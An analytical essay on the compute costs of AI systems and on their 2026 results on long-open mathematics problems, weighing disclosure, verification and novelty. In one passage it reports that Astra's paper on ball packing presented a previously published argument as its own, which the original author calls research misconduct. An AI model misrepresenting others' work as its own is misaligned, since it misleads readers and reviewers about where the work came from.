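Ord replied in the forum discussion of that post that METR's data show even better returns at small budgets than Redwood described. For some models, he estimated by eye that the time horizon grew as the fifth power of compute or faster, so doubling the compute would extend the horizon at least 32-fold. At higher budgets the returns become poor. The same model's hourly cost can therefore look low or very high depending on the budget at which someone measures it, which may explain much of the disagreement between Ord and Redwood.

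According to AISI's figures, the leading models needed 2.5 million tokens to reach a 2-hour horizon, or 1.25 million per hour of human work, and 50 million to reach a 14-hour horizon, or about 3.6 million per hour. At a constant price per token, the cost per hour of human work almost triples as the tasks become seven times as long. This rough check supports Ord's view that the hourly cost rises, although he compares successive models rather than token budgets. It does not show that the rise is exponential.

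*The Price of Progress* by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, quoted in METR's review of capability measures, found that any fixed level of capability becomes dramatically cheaper over time, while the best available performance continues to require higher spending. For a problem that nobody has solved, the relevant price is that of the best available performance.

### From hours to months

These measurements mostly cover tasks between one minute and about 16 hours, a roughly thousandfold range. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's trend to a working month (167 hours, about ten times METR's 16-hour limit) and a working year (2,000 hours, 125 times the limit). The projection's uncertainty ranges reflect differences between models but not the limited sample of tasks.

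The choice of curve greatly changes the result over this distance. The table starts from AISI's estimate of 50 million tokens for a 14-hour task at 80% success. The power law and the exponential curve also match AISI's estimate of 2.5 million tokens for a 2-hour task. The proportional curve does not match the 2-hour estimate and is included only for comparison.

| Assumed cost curve | One month (167 hours) | One year (2,000 hours) |
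|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 600 million tokens | 7 billion tokens |
| Power law, exponent 1.54 | 2.3 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens |
| Exponential | 390 trillion tokens | about 10<sup>85</sup> tokens |

The power law and the exponential curve agree exactly at 2 hours and at 14 hours, but they differ by a factor of about 170,000 at one month.

One result from longer tasks fits the power law better than the exponential curve. AISI cites MirrorCode, an Epoch AI test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. A recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on work that would have taken an engineer weeks. For a task that takes a person two working weeks, the power law predicts about 700 million tokens and the exponential curve about 90 billion. But this is a single success, so it doesn't show how many tokens a model needs to reach a fixed success rate, and a model rebuilding a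 program can test its work as it goes.

Some problems would take far longer than a year. A problem that takes one person a decade, or 20,000 hours, is 1,250 times as long as METR's 16-hour limit. That is a larger jump than from one minute to 16 hours, which is a factor of 960.

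## What happened when compute was spent on problems open for decades?

Nobody has timed people on tasks that take ten years, so tests with known human times don't include problems close to the hardest ones. The best available evidence comes from mathematics, where AI systems settled a series of decades-old questions during 2026. Estimating how much compute such problems take requires knowing how many the developers tried and solved, how much compute they used, what people contributed and who checked the result. Most published accounts leave out at least one of these.

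### January to July

In January, Terence Tao estimated that AI tools could solve 1–2% of the open Erdős problems with minimal human help. This was a judgement, not a measured rate. In work described by Adamczewski and Bloom, Tsoukalas and colleagues got a similar figure when they ran a proof-search agent on all 353 Erdős problem statements then available in a public Lean library. The agent resolved nine, or 2.5%.

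Even with a complete list, the success rate depends on what one counts. The nine statements belong to seven problems, because the library splits some problems into parts and includes variants. Adamczewski and Bloom count only four of the seven as unambiguously resolved. The answer to one of the other three depends on the meaning of "density". The agent disproved the claim on one reading and proved it on another, while a third reading remains open.

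The first solution to a famous problem was OpenAI's counterexample to the unit distance conjecture in May. Erdős had conjectured that the number of unit-distance pairs among *n* points grows more slowly than *n*<sup>1+δ</sup> for every fixed δ above zero. OpenAI's model found an infinite family of arrangements with about *n*<sup>1+δ</sup> pairs for one such δ. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a company article on AI proofs.

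OpenAI said it had evaluated the model on "a collection of Erdős problems", in a statement quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. The collection could have contained ten problems or several hundred, so we can't calculate a success rate from this one solution. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that the most impressive results have come from inside AI companies, which have disclosed little about the experiments behind them.

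OpenAI sent this proof privately to independent mathematicians, who checked it and wrote a 19-page companion paper. The company had reason to be careful. In October 2025 its then vice-president Kevin Weil had wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The model had found solutions already in the literature.

A later effort translated the unit distance proof into Lean. The original is 18 pages long and the translation is 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relies on a deep result that Lean's library did not yet contain. A human author can cite such a result in a sentence, but the Lean version had to derive it from first principles. Finding a proof can therefore take much less compute than writing a version that a proof checker accepts.

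In July Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a map built from polynomials can be reversed by another such map. He said he discovered it using Claude Fable 5. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* describes the announcement as a tweet. Readers can easily check an explicit counterexample of this kind by direct calculation, but it is much harder to determine how much compute the search used or how much of it Alpöge guided himself.

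### Ten results for about $2,000

On 1 August OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of Astra. Willison (2026) quotes the company as saying the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that each result "resolves or makes substantial progress on" a long-standing open problem, so calling the whole set "solved" would be a slight overstatement.

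OpenAI said the tokens needed to find the ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in total at GPT-5.6 Sol's developer prices, according to a statement quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The natural reading is about $200 per problem. Willison understood the statement as less than $2,000 per problem, or up to $20,000 in total, but OpenAI's wording fits the lower figure better.

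Sol's prices were used in place of Astra's because OpenAI had not yet released Astra. Adamczewski and Bloom later found that Astra's prices were about twice as high, so the same tokens would cost around $4,000, or $400 per problem.

More importantly, the figure covers only the tokens needed to find these ten solutions. OpenAI calls the ten "a selection", and Willison points out that it did not say how many other problems it had spent money on without success. As an illustration, if Astra had solved 3% of the problems OpenAI tried, the share it solved in Epoch AI's test a month later, the company would have tried more than 330. At $200 an attempt, each solution would have cost about $6,700.

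OpenAI says its system generated the mathematical arguments, while its staff helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs in Lean, according to Mint's *OpenAI's unreleased Astra AI solves 10 maths problems researchers couldn't crack*. noze reports that the release names the Lean theorem, file and axioms for each of twelve main results. Someone checking whether Lean proved the right claims can therefore read twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The release lists the proofs as "agent-reviewed", and peer review had not begun.

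### A fixed list and a fixed budget

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős is the best controlled of the year's cases. Thomas Bloom chose its 68 conjectures from the 652 Erdős problems still open in August, looking for those that seemed most difficult and interesting. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It had no internet access, but could use Lean, mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. An attempt counted only if an independent checking program accepted a complete Lean proof of the conjecture or of its negation. People had chosen the problems and made sure the Lean statements were right, but they took no part in the search.

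GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems in this official run, for $218 and $247. Epoch AI gave it further attempts with larger budgets and different agent set-ups. It solved five problems across all attempts.

| Problem | Subject | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| #74 | Colouring networks that are nearly two-colourable | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| #126 | Primes that divide the sums of pairs of numbers | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
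| #1 | Sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| #548 | Trees contained in large networks | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| #571 | How many links a network can have while avoiding a pattern | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Epoch AI puts the compute cost of the five solutions at more than $220,000 "across all attempts", and that of the official run at roughly $20,000. The smaller figure matches the run's planned limit of $20,400 (68 × $300), not its actual cost.

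OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the test software priced its tokens at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates. Adamczewski and Bloom note in a footnote that attempts recorded as reaching the $300 limit actually cost between $545 and $572. Sixty-five attempts reached that limit. Together with the three that reached a solution, they cost about $36,000 to $38,000.

One of those three was the disproof of problem #1, which cost $405 at the correct prices. Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the official score because it exceeded $300. Their correction cannot undo every effect of the mistake, because Astra's budget display showed only about $160 when it had spent $300, and Astra might have paced its work differently with an accurate display.

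The wording "across all attempts" suggests that the $220,000 includes the official run, although Epoch AI gives no breakdown. If so, the additional attempts cost at least about $180,000. The official run had found three solutions, counting problem #1, and the additional attempts found two more, at about $90,000 each. Only about $1,300 of the additional spending went to solving #74 and #126 again.

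The successful attempts in the table cost about $4,600 in total, or about 2% of the $220,000, and the rest went on attempts that failed. A company that published only the successful attempts could truthfully report solving five important open problems for a few hundred dollars each, although each solution cost $44,000 with the failures included. Even the official run, at its nominal limit, works out at $10,200 per solution, close to Adamczewski and Bloom's own estimate of $10,000.

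Astra's success rate also varied widely between problems. It solved two problems on every attempt and never solved 56 others, despite 172 complete attempts, two to five at each. Judging by the success rates in the table, a single attempt at each of the 68 problems would solve about three on average. Repeated attempts raised this to five. Schaeffer and colleagues' analysis predicts this pattern for sets in which many problems have a near-zero chance of being solved.

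The attempts cannot distinguish problems that Astra has a near-zero chance of solving from problems it cannot solve at all. If Astra had a 10% chance of solving a problem, it would fail three times in a row 73% of the time. Some of the 56 may therefore need only a few more attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom would like to see a systematic study of how the number of solutions increases with the budget and number of attempts, since their extra runs were not designed to measure this.

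These costs include writing a full Lean proof, unlike OpenAI's $2,000 figure for finding its ten solutions. An argument like the one for the unit distance problem would have been very hard to formalise for $300, even if the model had found it immediately. FrontierMath Erdős may therefore underestimate what Astra can do in ordinary mathematics, as Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge.

### Ten thousand agents, then three hours per result

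OpenAI used a very different amount of compute for its September Navier–Stokes result. The company announced that its agents had resolved a version of the problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Hindustan Times reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted papers the same day showing that certain fluid equations can break down in finite time under a smooth outside force.

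If all of the roughly 10,000 agents worked at once, each day of the run amounted to about 240,000 agent-hours. That figure indicates the run's scale but not its cost, because agents can spend much of their time waiting and their token use can differ by orders of magnitude. The number of agents also doesn't show how many were needed, since thousands may have pursued approaches that contributed nothing to the proof.

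On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. Its model had tried about 4,000, so the claimed success rate was 9.3%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%. The full solutions alone cover about 234 problems, a rate of 5.9%. Such rates depend heavily on the choice of problems, and Leech and colleagues contrast the 9.3% with a rate of 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement.

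For most problems, people contributed little beyond a single prompt. Zvi (2026) says in *New Math from OpenAI* that the prompt was to resolve the problem and present a full solution even if it was "open". OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, with summaries of the model's attempts at those ten, so outsiders cannot check how uniform the procedure was.

The results took an average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro compute each. Leech and colleagues convert this, very roughly, to between 1 million and 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000. The average includes only solutions the model found and leaves out the more than 3,600 problems on which it had no result to report. If the unsuccessful attempts cost the same, the whole effort cost $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per claimed result and $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution. The true cost could be higher if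 the model worked longer on the problems it failed to solve.

The most celebrated result in the release is a proof, in a 199-page paper, that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all the relevant zeros have real part exactly 1/2. Earlier work had excluded zeros only from a region that narrows as the imaginary part grows. OpenAI says the result did not come from its standard procedure. Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than the average of three hours, but they have no figure.

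The release contains apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems ranked as most important. The model therefore succeeded on at least 18% of the problems OpenAI tried from that group, compared with at most 8% of the others. These figures depend on the AI ranking and on proofs that nobody has fully checked, but they suggest that a problem's importance is a poor guide to how much compute a model will need to solve it.

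### How much of the October release is verified?

Sources disagree on how many of the October results have complete Lean proofs. Leech and colleagues say 42%, or about 156 of the 372 problems. The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) quotes The Economist as saying that only 127 of the papers come with code that guarantees their logical consistency. The first figure seems to count problems and the second papers, which may explain part of the difference, since one problem can have several papers. Nothing published so far reconciles the two. Even the higher figure leaves more than 200 problems without a complete formal proof.

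Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired another fourteen. Leech and colleagues regard such repairs as normal in advanced mathematics. All three withdrawn manuscripts lacked Lean proofs, according to Zvi.

A formal proof also has to prove the right statement. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed in general that the release's Lean statements matched the original problems. The zeta result was an easier case because its statement takes nine lines and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard library, and someone outside OpenAI had already reproduced the check.

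Some of the results depend on others that nobody has confirmed. The release contains a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with integer coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. This proof uses two other new results from the release, and an error in either would leave it incomplete, so the 372 results cannot be counted as independent successes.

*Slopocalypse*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics site, is more critical. It calls the release careless, says that some of the proofs are wrong, and questions whether the Lean checks can be trusted, particularly for Navier–Stokes. The withdrawals support the complaint about errors. The post also asks whether the model drew on mathematicians' private work, but does not establish that it did. If it did, that would matter a great deal for any estimate of the compute needed, because a model given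 the main idea needs much less search.

FrontierMath Erdős, an independent benchmark, tracks Adamczewski and Bloom's 68 conjectures. By 29 October, its page listed 17 as solved by someone, many of them in OpenAI's release. Astra had failed on 12 of those 17 in all of Epoch AI's attempts. The newer results were not subject to the benchmark's $300 limit, so they do not show whether the later model was better or simply used more compute.

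### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge's work on the Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, began in earnest on the day of OpenAI's October release. It ended about six weeks later, on 16 November, with a proof of the generalised form, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). It is hard to infer the compute used from the duration, because one conversation with Claude and ten thousand simultaneous copies could both last six weeks. Press accounts of the proof give no token count or price.

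Alpöge did much more than write a prompt. According to Hindustan Times, he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov's argument relies on a calculus technique that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced it with a series of linked transformations and that Claude determined its length. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that Claude suggested the square root of a quantity *X* in the argument.

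Alpöge says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end and that he has not mastered some of the mathematics it used. The proof therefore depended on both of them, and it would be misleading to credit it to Claude alone or to treat the price of the tokens as all it required. Claude might not have found the proof without Alpöge's choice of approach, and its failed run in the summer is weak evidence that this choice mattered.

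No other result of the year has been formally checked as thoroughly as this one. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it using several independent proof checkers, according to their joint statement, quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two of these checkers have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect argument. The communities ran the checks on an exported copy of the proof that could not execute any code hidden in the original files.

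Another reviewer, Sutherland, compiled all 175,187 files. One checker accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and another in just over three minutes. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. Formally checking a finished proof of this size can take very little time. Understanding it takes longer, and the Clay Mathematics Institute will wait at least two years after an eligible publication before it considers awarding the prize.

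The 17 million lines are also a poor measure of how much work the proof took. By early December, others had shortened it to 300,000 lines, and to 76,000 with extreme compression, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*. Large quantities of Lean have also become quick to produce. In September, Anthropic announced that Claude, working largely on its own, had formalised the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. That project ran to 13 million lines, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*.

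### Anthropic's proof in complexity theory

In late November Anthropic published a further result, a 70-page paper titled *VP ≠ VNP over every field* that lists Claude as its only author. The paper claims to prove a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979 about how many additions and multiplications certain calculations require.

The main example compares two quantities computed from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. On larger grids both are sums of many products, more than six billion for a 13 × 13 grid. Known shortcuts make the determinant quick to calculate. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, meaning that the number of operations it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. His conjecture is an algebraic relative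 of the P versus NP problem, which the paper does not settle.

Anthropic attributes the proof to an internal research version of Claude and released about 73,000 lines of Lean with it, according to kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи*. The proof passed checks by Lean and a second program, but Anthropic warns in its documentation that no human mathematician has checked it. Chip.pl's *Claude zmierzył się z matematycznym problemem sprzed 47 lat* (2026) says the model reportedly developed the argument by itself before formalising it.

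The result is therefore a strong claim with formal support, but its verification is at an earlier stage than the Riemann proof's. Coverage gives neither the amount of compute used nor the number of other problems Anthropic tried, so the result doesn't yet show how much compute it takes to solve a 47-year-old problem.

### Why these cases do not form a cost curve

| Case in 2026 | Problems tried | Problems solved | Compute or price | Human part | Verification |
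|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problems, January | No fixed list | 1–2%, by Tao's estimate | Unknown | Minimal | Varied |
| Unit distance, May | A collection of unknown size | 1 | No figure | Unclear in the search; people checked the proof | Independent mathematicians, later Lean |
| Astra's ten results, August | Unknown | 10, some only in part | About $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices | Helped with manuscripts and Lean | Lean; no peer review at release |
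| FrontierMath Erdős, official run | 68 | 2 | $20,400 planned; about $37,000 spent | Chose the problems and reviewed statements | Lean |
| FrontierMath Erdős, all attempts | 68 | 5 | Over $220,000 | As above, with varied agent set-ups | Lean |
| Forced Navier–Stokes, September | Unknown | 1 | About 10,000 agents | Unclear | Lean check, disputed |
| OpenAI's release, October | About 4,000 | 372 claimed, about 234 in full | Average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro compute per result | Mostly a single prompt | Lean for 127 papers or 42% of problems |
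| Riemann hypothesis, November | 1, after a failed run in summer | 1 | About six weeks; no compute figure | Alpöge chose the approach and supplied key ideas | Lean and several independent checkers |
| Valiant's conjecture, November | Unknown | 1 claimed | No figure | Unclear | Lean; no mathematician had checked it at release |

We can't plot compute against expert hours for these problems because no row in the table gives the hours experts would have needed.

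One way around this is to use problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but not yet published. Adamczewski and Bloom describe First Proof, a project that takes such problems from its contributors' own research. In its second round, expert referees passed at least one AI solution for seven of the ten problems. The contributors could in principle say how long each problem took them, but the project chooses problems with short proofs, so it leaves out those that take decades.

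The compute figures also lack a common unit. Some are in dollars at the prices of two different models, and others are in hours of a subscription product, number of agents or weeks of one person's time. Astra in August and the unreleased model in October may also need very different amounts of compute for the same problem, so a trend line through both would mix the effect of harder problems with the effect of better training.

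A budget limit makes problems look cheaper to solve than they are, even when the developer reports every failure. If an attempt costs $100 and the limit is $300, a model gets three attempts at each problem. Each attempt might succeed half the time on one kind of problem and one time in a thousand on another. Without a limit, a solution would cost $200 on average for the first kind and $100,000 for the second. Among problems solved within the limit, the averages would be about $157 and $200. The 500-fold difference almost disappears because the model fails on nearly all the harder problems and solves only the few where it gets lucky within three attempts. FrontierMath Erdős has such a limit, and any time limit in OpenAI's October procedure would have the same effect.

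In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, which Adamczewski and Bloom summarise, Tao raised related concerns about undisclosed failures, undisclosed costs, unclear human guidance and the possibility that solutions were already in the training data. Failures are rarely disclosed, but Defector mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity. That is at least twenty times the estimated average for a successful result in October. Mathematicians have very few such figures for their hardest problems.

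The available numbers conflict with a simple extrapolation from the timed tests. AISI's figures for 14-hour tasks work out to about 3.6 million tokens per expert hour. At that rate, the 1–20 million tokens of an average October result would correspond to a task of less than six hours. Counting failed attempts, at the same number of tokens each, raises this to between 3 and 60 hours. Either the October model needed far fewer tokens per expert hour than the models AISI tested, or most of the problems it solved would have taken a well-chosen expert days rather than years. Both may be true, and nobody can tell how much each contributed without knowing how many hours experts would have needed.

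## Did the solutions need new concepts?

An AI system could solve an old problem by finding a new concept, or by combining known techniques more widely and patiently than people do. More compute should help with combining, since more attempts cover more combinations, but it may not help if a proof needs a concept that the model never produces. Three of the best-known proofs of 2026 show how hard it is to tell a new concept from a new combination of known techniques.

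### Number theory in a problem about points

For eighty years, the best known arrangements for the unit distance problem came from square grids. In a grid with spacing 1, each point away from the edge has 4 neighbours at distance 1 but 12 at distance 5, because 5² equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid by a factor of five turns those distances into 1, which triples the number of unit-distance pairs. Distances whose squares can be written as a sum of two squares in more ways give even more pairs. Algebraic number theory provides a way to count these sums, by factoring whole numbers in larger number systems.

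The grids need only the simplest part of this theory. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, OpenAI's model found a sophisticated way to use further tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Most mathematicians had also believed Erdős's conjecture, so they had less reason to look for a counterexample.

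The model's first construction was only just good enough. In *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson puts its gain in the exponent at about 10<sup>−38</sup>. Even with 10<sup>80</sup> points, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, this would multiply the number of pairs by only about 1 + 2 × 10<sup>−36</sup>. The mathematician Will Sawin then improved the model's approach, raising the gain in the exponent to 0.014, which gives a factor of about 13 for the same number of points.

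Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation". Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto called it an intimidating construction and a really impressive piece of work. Both comments come from a companion article that OpenAI solicited, and Tsimerman announced in July that he was joining the company. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* quotes Daniel Litt, from Scientific American, calling the proof "the unique interesting result produced autonomously by AI so far".

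The proof connected two existing branches of mathematics in a new way, but it did not create a new branch. Within days, four mathematicians used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, that a set of numbers cannot have both few distinct sums and few distinct products. Their counterexample uses real numbers, and the version for whole numbers remains open.

### Two methods made compatible

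All the zeros of the zeta function that matter for the primes have a real part between 0 and 1. OpenAI's October proof rules out a quarter of this range by showing that no zero has a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, between 0 and 1/8. The proof also covers the wider family of Dirichlet *L*-functions and excludes Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions that have long been an obstacle for number theorists.

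As a result, the standard estimate for the number of primes below *x* is off by at most roughly *x*<sup>7/8</sup>. The Riemann hypothesis would reduce this to roughly *x*<sup>1/2</sup>. For the primes below 10<sup>80</sup>, of which there are about 5 × 10<sup>77</sup>, the October result limits the error to around 10<sup>70</sup>, and the Riemann hypothesis would limit it to around 10<sup>40</sup>.

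The decisive step is a sieve, a method for estimating how many numbers are left after removing those divisible by certain primes. Leech and colleagues report that the sieve is new, but that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing comparison methods compatible. They also quote an online verdict of "nothing much" on originality and add a question mark to it.

The number theorist Frank Calegari, by contrast, considered the theorem very strong and wrote that "no one ever imagined" anyone could prove it without also settling the Riemann hypothesis. Both verdicts could be right, since one is about the proof's methods and the other is about its result. Together they suggest that experts had underestimated what existing methods could prove. An expert's opinion that a problem needs a new idea is therefore weak evidence that compute cannot solve it.

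### The chain of theta lifts

Before the Riemann proof, Claude had produced a weaker result about the same zeros, raising the share known to lie on the central line from 41.6% to 67.2% in August. The abstract of *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* attributes the arithmetic input to earlier work by Hugh Montgomery. Anthropic presented the result as extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas, and said it did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis.

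The November proof started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 argument, which depends on counting zeros with repetition. Suppose a nonzero polynomial of degree *D* vanishes *m* times at each of *N* points, where *m* is called the multiplicity. A nonzero polynomial cannot have more zeros than its degree, even counted with repetition, so *mN* ≤ *D* and *N* is at most *D*/*m*. A larger multiplicity therefore gives a tighter limit on *N*. Mathematicians check the multiplicity by taking derivatives, which whole numbers do not have.

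Levent Alpöge's proof replaces the multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift is an established operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another with a different kind of symmetry. The chain has about √*X* lifts, where *X* is the size of the sum over primes that the proof has to control. If *X* is a trillion, that is about a million lifts.

Press accounts disagree about who thought of the chain. Hindustan Times credits Alpöge with it and Claude with working out its length. Freedom Bunker (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the work towards the right setting and that Claude then supplied the chain, a step he expects to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". Both accounts draw on the same four-page note. Alpöge relied on a machine-written summary to describe Claude's parts, and he warns in a footnote that his description "might make zero sense". IBTimes UK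 reports that he has not fully mastered some of the mathematics, including higher-rank automorphic forms, which belong to the theory behind theta lifts.

If Alpöge had the idea of replacing the multiplicity and Claude found how many lifts were needed, a person supplied the central concept. If Claude proposed the chain, the proof is much better evidence that a model can produce such a concept. In June, in a profile that Willison quotes, Terence Tao envisioned people taking the creative parts of large projects while AI does most of the technical work. Neither version fits that division well, because by Alpöge's account Claude made the crucial steps near the end.

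The chain could also count as either kind of solution. Repeating an established operation a million times seems to take only patience, but using the repetitions in place of derivatives may be a new idea. Tao had said in March that the hypothesis would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection, and the link between Stepanov's method and theta lifts may be such a connection. According to Understanding AI, the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to tell whether it contains ideas that will help with other problems.

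James Maynard of Oxford called the proof a historic milestone, according to Omni's *AI-chefen*, which cites Nature. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal called Alpöge's note messy and thought he should have explained the proof better before releasing it. These comments are about the proof's importance and presentation, so they don't settle whether its concepts are new.

### Ideas that were already in print

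OpenAI's ten August results include clearer examples of recombination. In one, Astra settled whether every group is sofic by finding a group that is not. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. It is sofic if simpler, finite structures can approximate it as closely as one likes.

Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge was stunned at first. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that he and some colleagues then found that the key step combined ideas from two papers from 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". In another of the ten, on packing balls in very high-dimensional spaces, the proof depends on an argument that Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator published in 2016.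 Astra's paper presented the argument as its own, which Miller considers research misconduct.

OpenAI announced that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, and later changed the wording. Fournier-Facio argues that the two earlier papers show people were still making progress on soficity. The model therefore had less left to do than the problem's age suggests. But specialists had access to both papers for seven years, and nobody combined them in this way. Missing citations are a serious fault, but they don't show that the combination was easy to find.

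The October proof of the Unique Games Conjecture seems to contain more new ideas. The conjecture concerns systems of equations in which each equation fixes the difference between two unknowns. According to the conjecture, even when 99% of the equations can hold at once, finding values that satisfy just 1% of them is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Attempts to prove this used error-correcting codes, which store information redundantly so that a few random checks can reveal mistakes.

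Dana Moshkovitz of the University of Texas at Austin, who has worked on the conjecture since about 2009, studied the proof for weeks with other specialists and GPT-6 Astra. She regards its innovation as a new code, "Hadamard with a noise test", according to the abstract of her talk in Planet Musings (2026). Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, says the code avoids limitations of the two standard codes that had blocked earlier attempts. One of those two is the Hadamard code, so the new code builds on an existing one.

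The October proof about polynomial equations with solutions in fractions also took a different route from earlier attempts. The problem had stayed open because nobody could write a suitable formula that picks out the whole numbers among the fractions. Leech and colleagues explain that the model's proof doesn't need one. If the unconfirmed results it relies on hold up, the model succeeded by departing from the standard approach rather than by pursuing it for longer.

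### Does AI mainly find counterexamples?

Several of the year's early successes were counterexamples, including those to the unit distance problem and the Jacobian conjecture. The physicist Matt Strassler, discussing Navier–Stokes in a post collected by Planet Musings, argues that finding a counterexample is much easier than proving that none exists, because one example is enough, while a proof has to cover every case.

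Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 problems in the October release, or 21%. Most of the remaining results are general proofs, which weakens the view that AI merely searches for examples.

The 21% does not show whether the model is better at finding counterexamples than at settling other problems, because that depends on how many of the roughly 4,000 problems have counterexamples. If 10% do, the model found about 20% of the counterexamples and settled 8% of the other problems. If 30% do, it found 6.5% of the counterexamples and settled 10.5% of the other problems. Nobody knows the true share, since most of the problems are still open.

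A counterexample can also require a lot of theory. A program cannot disprove the unit distance conjecture by checking arrangements one at a time, because the conjecture is about what happens as the number of points grows without limit. The model had to construct an infinite family of arrangements and prove that it exceeded the conjectured bound. A model can also find a general proof by trying known techniques until one succeeds, so the share of counterexamples is weak evidence of how many of the proofs needed new concepts.

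The choice of problems also affected the early evidence. Quanta Magazine gives two reasons why Erdős problems suit AI. Most are in number theory, combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging) and graph theory (the study of networks), which have been easier for language models than other areas. They also vary widely in difficulty and importance, so some are within reach of a system with uneven abilities. Thomas Bloom had also collected problems scattered across more than 1,000 papers and worked out what the ambiguous ones should mean.

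These reasons fit Gowers's guess that language models do best where trying many ideas eventually works. But the October results cover most broad areas of mathematics, so the accessibility of these fields can no longer explain all of the progress. If the successes had stayed within these fields, that would have been evidence of a ceiling on what models can do in other kinds of mathematics. The range of fields doesn't show whether each result needed a new concept, and for most of the 372, nobody has published a careful answer.

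### Unoriginal, unreadable or unhelpful

Critics say that AI proofs contain no new ideas, that people can't read them, and that mathematicians learn little from them. These complaints often appear together, but they apply to different proofs. Critics questioned the originality of the non-sofic group, although it is easy to follow. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the computer scientist Yuen (2026) felt its importance "in my bones" and called it simple and easy to describe.

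The 166-page Navier–Stokes paper drew the other two complaints. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Maynard said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that the paper does not explain which parts are important and which are routine, and that so far it "doesn't teach us much". He thought it could still advance the field after serious rewriting. Neither told NPR that the proof lacked new ideas. New ideas may be hard to spot in a badly written paper, and mathematicians cannot judge how original an argument is until they understand it.

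Maynard also signed an 11 September statement in which 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, criticised "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. OpenAI had announced its result while Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster were nearing their own, and Maynard regretted that a possible showcase for collaboration had become a messy battle. This criticism concerns how the companies behave, so someone who considers the proof highly original could agree with it, though the statement is sometimes treated as a verdict on AI mathematics.

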